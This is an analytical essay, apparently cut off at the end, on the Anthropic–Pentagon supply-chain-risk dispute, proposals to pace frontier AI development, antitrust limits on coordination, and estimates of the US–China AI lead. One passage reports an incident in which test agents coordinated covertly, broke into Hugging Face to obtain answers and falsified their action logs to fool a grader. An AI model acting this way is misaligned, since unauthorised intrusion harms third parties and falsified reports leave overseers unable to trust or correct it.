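American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision.

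Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov, the version for national security users. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it apparently did not consider them dangerous then.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials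 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As the court pointed out, Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

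Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

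Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, one law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

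Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. The government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but choosing another vendor did not require it to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

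A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it under the 2018 law. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the ruling contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

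The Pentagon narrowed its technical argument during the litigation. Anthropic cannot alter Claude Gov or switch it off after delivery. The government dropped its claim that the company could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court accepted that Anthropic trains the model and could supply a changed version later.

This worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch refusals of routine work but could miss a rare one in combat. A competitor's model could also refuse, though, since other developers train theirs to refuse some requests too. On the majority's reading, those developers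 might also be manipulating their products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and the appeals ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

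Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that the California court identified as the obstacle to agreement, so his description may be inaccurate.

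### What the other companies did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. They had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just signed with a customer Anthropic was losing. But Hegseth's January order suggests that OpenAI accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause. It is unclear whether the safety layer added limits that the Pentagon could not set aside.

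The January order would also apply to new contracts with Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon had already chosen for GenAI.mil. Hegseth's remark about other vendors implies that neither company had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, but he was bargaining at the time and had a reason to portray Anthropic as alone.

Some of their employees did support Anthropic. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities, and 38 employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. But they could not bind their employers, and OpenAI had already made its deal. Trade associations also backed Anthropic in court, but to defend suppliers against the government rather than to defend a limit on weapons. In California, their main concerns were that contractors would have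 to rebuild products that used Claude and might face similar punishment without warning.

One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That loss came from the government's wider ban, since the FDA's work does not involve autonomous weapons. Anthropic itself estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

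Anthropic survived the refusal and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found refusing much harder.

### Authority over a supplier, and China

The officials who attacked Anthropic argued mostly about who had authority over the military. Trump wrote that he would not let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars", and Hegseth accused it of seeking "veto power" over operations. Neither post mentions China. MeriTalk reported that after a court ruling in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". That month, with the United States at war with Iran, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation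 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Officials cited China more directly when they opposed calls to slow AI development, which Amodei had joined with his plan for pacing. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, said on 23 September, according to MeriTalk. Trump likewise argued that China would benefit from American restrictions on AI. Neither man was speaking about the contract dispute, though the same argument could be made against limits on autonomous weapons.

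Some critics of the designation also worried about competition. The CSET researchers who studied the PLA's purchase requests were concerned that Washington had cut off a leading frontier developer, according to The Decoder. They want the Pentagon to build closer partnerships with such companies, bring in their engineers, and avoid "dramatic public confrontations". Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, also supported a rehearing. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that Panetta and others argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI.

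The CSET researchers are probably right that the break does some harm. The extent of the harm depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace Claude, and it reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. But the researchers' argument is about access to a good supplier, and the Pentagon could also have kept that access if Anthropic had dropped its limits.

### Should a company limit what an army may do?

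Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, puts the Pentagon's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander needs to know in advance what his equipment will do. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, that was a bad idea, because the military can't wait for a company to answer the phone during a missile attack.

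This argument is stronger if China accepts no such limits. No Chinese company is publicly known to have imposed any on the PLA, and the party leadership could probably overrule one that tried.

China has no independent company, court or legislature that could hold the PLA to a limit, but this doesn't show that the PLA accepts none. Official doctrine calls for human control, while PLA units have asked for swarms that would attack on their own. Outsiders can't tell whether the doctrine or the requests would matter more in a war.

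Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that policy holds, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the armed forces very little. Hegseth presumably wanted to be free to change the policy without asking a supplier.

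Amodei's case for the weapons limit does not depend on what China does. A weapon that cannot reliably tell friendly soldiers from enemies endangers the army that uses it. If the PLA rushed such a weapon into service, copying it would only expose American troops to the same danger.

This is a good reason not to use Claude in such weapons now, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to have the final say. The Pentagon has its own testers, who know more about the battlefield, while Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails. Reliability may also improve, and some autonomy could be worth the errors, for instance when jamming cuts a drone off from its operator. A limit that lapsed once a weapon passed agreed tests would address Amodei's concern better than a permanent ban.

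The surveillance limit has a different basis. It protects Americans from their own government, and nothing the PLA does makes that protection less valuable.

### Closing the route to another supplier

Anthropic could hold the Pentagon to its limits only while the Pentagon wanted Claude more than it wanted to remove them. Once OpenAI was willing to supply a model, Anthropic faced the consequences of refusing and had no control over what the replacement would do.

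A joint refusal would have been stronger, because the Pentagon could hardly label every American frontier developer a supply chain risk without losing access to their models. But the companies might face trouble under competition law, and a single company that accepted the Pentagon's terms could take all the business. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, and he could have threatened the others too. The appeals court has since made refusing riskier. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they turn down Pentagon demands.

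If a common contract standard required every supplier to offer the same terms, no supplier could gain an advantage by dropping its limits on use. Hegseth's January order sets such a standard, but it works against limits by requiring every supplier to permit any lawful use.

The clause still leaves the law as a limit. If Congress prohibited weapons that kill without a human decision, or restricted the use of AI to analyse Americans' data, the Pentagon could not escape the rule by changing suppliers. Such a law could also cover the Pentagon's use of open-weight models, which a developer's terms cannot control.

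## The 2026 proposal that AI companies slow down together

In the week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it weakened one of its safety commitments. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. In earlier versions, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

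As Semafor reported it, the condition covers any competitor, whether OpenAI or DeepSeek. OpenAI was much more likely to trigger it, because the leading American developers are closer to each other in capability than to the Chinese ones. Anthropic would have had much the same reason to drop the pledge even if China had no AI industry.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei had made the argument about China a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that anyone with enough data and computing power can follow it. If every company in the democracies stopped,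 he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could make them stop. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies denied China chips and used the time gained to build more carefully.

By June, Amodei was worried that governments were moving too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. In July, AI industry employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei adopted the phrase for his next essay.

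*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and gave two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

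His other reason was an accident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the model's agents began communicating through a shared software repository, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, because they expected to find some of the test's answers there. They then doctored the records of their actions to deceive the automated grader. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

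He also says a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when others first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers could use the extra time to study how and why.

Neither reason answers his January objection, since authoritarian countries could still carry on. Amodei instead asked for less. Pacing, as he defines it, lets training continue but gives companies time to make their models safe and lets outsiders confirm that the models are safe. It ends before China can take the lead.

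### The three steps

The first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outside experts permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

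This step makes the others possible. If two companies agree to spend three months on safety before training a new model, each will suspect the other of starting early. An evaluator at each company could confirm whether either had done so, without the companies seeing each other's code. Anthropic adopted this step immediately and without conditions.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei thinks regulation is the best way to do this because it also binds companies that would never volunteer. But laws take time to pass, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

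The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He admits that compliance would be hard to verify, and he doesn't think the three steps have to happen strictly in order.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of a new model but do little about recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies before any release.

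### The ceiling that China sets

Under the September essay's proposal, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If democracies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead.

Amodei's rule can be put as a sum. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *s* the number of months by which pacing delays American models, and *g* the number of months by which American policy delays Chinese ones. The lead that remains is

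L − s + g

and the rule is that it must not fall below zero. In the passage of his November essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei puts American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But in September he hoped for "an extra year or two" in which to make AI safer. If the lead is nine months, pacing alone can't provide that much time. American policy would have to delay Chinese developers by another three to 15 months, or China would have to slow down too.

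This is why he pairs pacing with measures against China. The Indian Express reports that he backs restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by November he was supporting three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. His plan does not provide the time he wants without these measures, though they are often taken for a separate, more hawkish part of his politics.

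The rule also allows only a temporary slowdown, because moving slower than China shrinks the American lead. If American models improved at 80 per cent of the Chinese pace, America would lose 2.4 months of its lead each year, and a nine-month lead would last less than four years. American companies would then have to match China's pace, however dangerous it was.

Slowing down as much as the rule allows would use up the whole lead, which would also create a situation that Anthropic says it wants to avoid. An Anthropic paper on competition with China describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a "commanding lead", and in the other, China is close to the frontier and the race is "neck-and-neck", which the company considers destabilising. Amodei presumably wants to keep some of the lead, but the rule as Bauschard reports it sets no amount.

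Secrecy makes it more important to keep part of the lead in reserve. Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, but the rule covers every project associated with the party, including any military project that has never published anything. CSET and RAND found no sign of such a project, but it probably would not have appeared in the sources they used. If American companies believed that they led by nine months, but that a hidden project might be four months ahead of the released Chinese models, they could safely give up only five months of their lead.

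### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

Amodei agrees with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run risks with alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that if the projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones".

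Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, thinks Amodei asserts this danger without demonstrating it. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would turn into military power. A country could have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and trained units to use it.

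He is right about the drones. They depend little on frontier models, and China's advantage in drone manufacturing would survive any American lead in AI. Hacking would have been a better example. If China had a hacking model that American defenders could not match, the gap could matter within weeks, though China would still be some way from dominating democracies.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's first ground is that Chinese projects might lose control of AI. The comparison with American companies is the weaker part of that ground, because the accident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown happened at OpenAI, and he writes that milder ones happened at Anthropic.

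Trying to extend the lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation about Chinese leaders, and American intelligence agencies see no current plan to invade. But the risk is a reason to prefer a modest lead to an overwhelming one, which favours pacing.

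### Why companies can't simply agree

Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The main obstacle is competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors make a bare agreement to limit what they produce, American courts usually condemn it without asking whether it had good effects. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to start training new models before March, customers would get better models later than they would have under competition. A customer who could show harm could sue for three times the damage.

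A safety motive would probably not make the agreement legal, because the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was harmful, and held that anyone who believed this of an industry should ask Congress for an exemption.

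The law still leaves them considerable freedom. It prohibits agreements, so a company that independently decides to delay its model doesn't break it. Companies can also publish safety research, lobby together for regulation, and adopt common tests that don't restrict output. It would be riskier for a chief executive to announce that he would delay a model if his competitors did the same, since a regulator could see this as an invitation to collude. Companies would also need to be careful with embedded evaluators, because a firm that works inside several companies could pass one company's training schedule to another.

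Congress could remove the competition-law obstacle by imposing the same delay on every company, which would make an agreement unnecessary, or by exempting safety agreements. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. Using the act this way would require a president who wanted a slowdown.

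The American Conservative makes a political version of the legal complaint, calling the proposal a plan for a cartel. It argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers far more than Anthropic and might also hurt open models, which it sees as the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that the man proposing a slowdown runs the leading company.

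Both have a point about motive, since an agreed slowdown tends to preserve the existing order. The rules Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt small start-ups but not well-funded challengers or developers of open-weight models that had nearly caught up. This is a better argument for a public authority setting the rules than for having no rules, and Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

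### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of these responses, only Altman's promise committed a competitor to anything specific, and it concerned checking, which the law allows, rather than the speed of development.

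On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In his next essay, Amodei described it as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor who visits and reads documents sees less than an evaluator who works inside the company, and no reported term of the accord limits how fast a company may develop AI. A voluntary accord also could not by itself protect companies from a competition suit if they agreed on a delay.

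Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. Thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. The magazine also objects to METR, a non-profit evaluator that claims to take no money from AI companies, because a co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. That link is much weaker than a direct payment, but a government could avoid both problems by licensing the evaluators or paying them from a levy on the industry.

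Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if this work was not good enough by January.

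According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security is directly relevant to China because a thief who copied the model's parameters would gain in a day the capabilities that distillation can only approximate.

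Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is about 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. The real setback is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei admits that this will make up for some of the lost time. Still, Anthropic accepted a delay without a large lead over OpenAI, nine months after it had given up its promise to pause in that position. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, though outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic that it would otherwise have started in November.

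The company is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The aim is to give human researchers time to study a new model before using it to help build the next one. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the waiting period delays Anthropic's progress by less than 14 days.

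A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. These limits would restrict how capable AI may become, whereas pacing restricts only the speed of progress. China poses an even harder problem for a limit on capability, because the limit has no natural end and a country that stops at a certain level will eventually lose any lead to one that does not.

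### From voluntary steps to law

The main change in Part 2 is its emphasis on legislation. Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now proposes five principles for a federal law, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and public reports of serious incidents;
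- tests and audits by the government or a licensed third party, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks;
- embedded evaluators with access like an employee's;
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor, which the authorities could extend;
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities, with power to stop training or use if a company does not meet them.

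The fourth principle comes closest to a speed limit. Its waiting period is several times longer than Anthropic's own 14 days, which suggests how far one company will go while its competitors do nothing. A law requiring the wait would bind OpenAI, Google and xAI on the same day, so none of them would gain by skipping it, and they would not need an agreement that might break competition law. Chinese developers would still be free to skip the wait.

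Thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much effect, because a company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei objects to a pause because of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. If the last two reasons are enough for him to oppose a pause, an agreement with Beijing would not change his mind.

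Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The China objection would apply in full to a ban in the United States alone, because the ban would far outlast any American lead. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing, so some version of Amodei's principles has a better chance than it had in September.

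### The answer from Washington

Trump rejected the slowdown within days of the first essay. He wrote, "Whoever wins AI wins," and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley took the same view, warning against "unilateral disarmament".

This would be a strong argument against a long American pause, but it largely doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which already assumes that China will not slow down and limits the American slowdown for that reason. Disarmament is also a poor comparison, because American companies would keep every model they have, continue building better ones, and end the slowdown before China caught up.

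Officials could make a better argument that the government does not know exactly how large the lead is, and that a slowdown is easier to start than to reverse once companies have moved staff and regulators have gained new powers. The armed forces might also need the whole lead in a crisis, the timing of which no one can predict. These are good reasons to keep part of the lead in reserve and to set an end date for any limit, but they don't justify rejecting pacing altogether unless one also believes that the dangers Amodei describes are small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that pacing would reduce the lead less than many people expect, since Chinese developers make part of their progress by following American ones.

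Trump's position was also less consistent than his posts suggested. He signed the accord two weeks later, so he evidently did not object to auditors and internal controls as long as companies accepted them voluntarily and did not slow down.

### The answer from Beijing

The Chinese response was hostile. Alberto writes that Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". It would be unusual for Xi to comment personally on an American executive's essay, so the phrase may well have come from a spokesman or the state press. The Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance.

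The accusation that Amodei wants to hold China back is accurate, and he would probably not dispute it. He wants to deny Chinese companies chips and stop them from distilling American models. The claim that he wants to shut China out is only partly right. His second step is explicitly for democracies, but the third would include China. In Part 2, he also praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

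His language probably makes that third step harder. He writes that "CCP-associated projects" are reckless, that China must not build AI first, and that Washington should hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks cooperation on safety. Chinese officials already suspected that American safety proposals were meant to protect an American lead, and Amodei is open about wanting his to do so. He would lose little by dropping the accusation of recklessness, particularly after the incidents at American companies, but dropping the chip controls would give up much of the time that pacing is supposed to provide.

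Hostile countries can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But by then their arsenals were roughly equal, so a limit did not leave either side behind. A joint limit on frontier AI today would keep China several months behind, with fewer chips to use for catching up. Beijing would find a limit easier to accept once the gap had narrowed, but Washington would be most reluctant to offer one then.

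## Whether American companies can slow down and stay ahead

Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already given a more general rule for how cautious the leader of an AI race can be without being overtaken.

### The leader's margin for safety

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c − s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would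 be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s − D*, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower has no reason to gamble as long as

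s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The most caution the leader can afford while still winning is therefore

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and it has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk of disaster falls to 40 per cent. The leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger or when it fears its rival less.

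Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their calculation uses only the follower's, since the follower decides whether to gamble. In today's race, American caution therefore depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. The Chinese military writers' fear of permanent American dominance is thus a problem for American safety too. Halving that fear would help as much as doubling the lead, and American officials who promise to dominate China with AI probably increase the fear.

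In this very simple model, one team wins everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. With several teams, the relevant gap is between the top two, and the leading American companies are much closer to each other than to any Chinese company. They can't use their lead over China for safety work while they are racing each other. The model also fixes each team's capability in advance, so a follower can't learn from the leader. Chinese developers do learn from American models, and how much they learn largely determines how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down.

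Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is about 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if both know everything, because a leader who sees a rival close behind skimps on safety. When enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill, it can be safer for both teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability.

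This result is not an argument against inspections. Teams in the model cannot make promises, so the result does not account for the benefit of knowing that a rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues think agreements could help teams avoid the worst outcomes.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. These figures use an index that combines many benchmarks, with data up to December 2025.

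Later estimates are similar. A joint American and British government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated a gap of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap might widen to nine months as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and American models.

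*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that "months behind" can mean two things. Analysts usually ask how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Someone planning a slowdown needs to know how long China will take to reach today's American level. The two numbers match only if both countries keep improving at the same speed, and a slowdown would change that.

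Even the usual measure of the lead, in months, varies with how it is calculated. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months and eight index points behind the best closed ones. But the American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in jumps, and an open-weight model may match a closed one from four months ago just as a new release moves the frontier well past both. Still, the three-month difference is almost half of the seven-month estimate, which makes it harder to tell how much of a lead companies would have to use in a slowdown.

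Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese AI had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In March, Anthropic's top model led by just 2.7 per cent. But a small percentage lead can represent a lot of time. In December 2025, the best American model scored 154 on Epoch's index and the best Chinese model scored 145. The difference was under 6 per cent, but at 14 points a year it amounted to about seven and a half months.

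All these estimates compare released models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers seem to rush theirs out. That would make the real lead about nine months.

### What following the leader is worth

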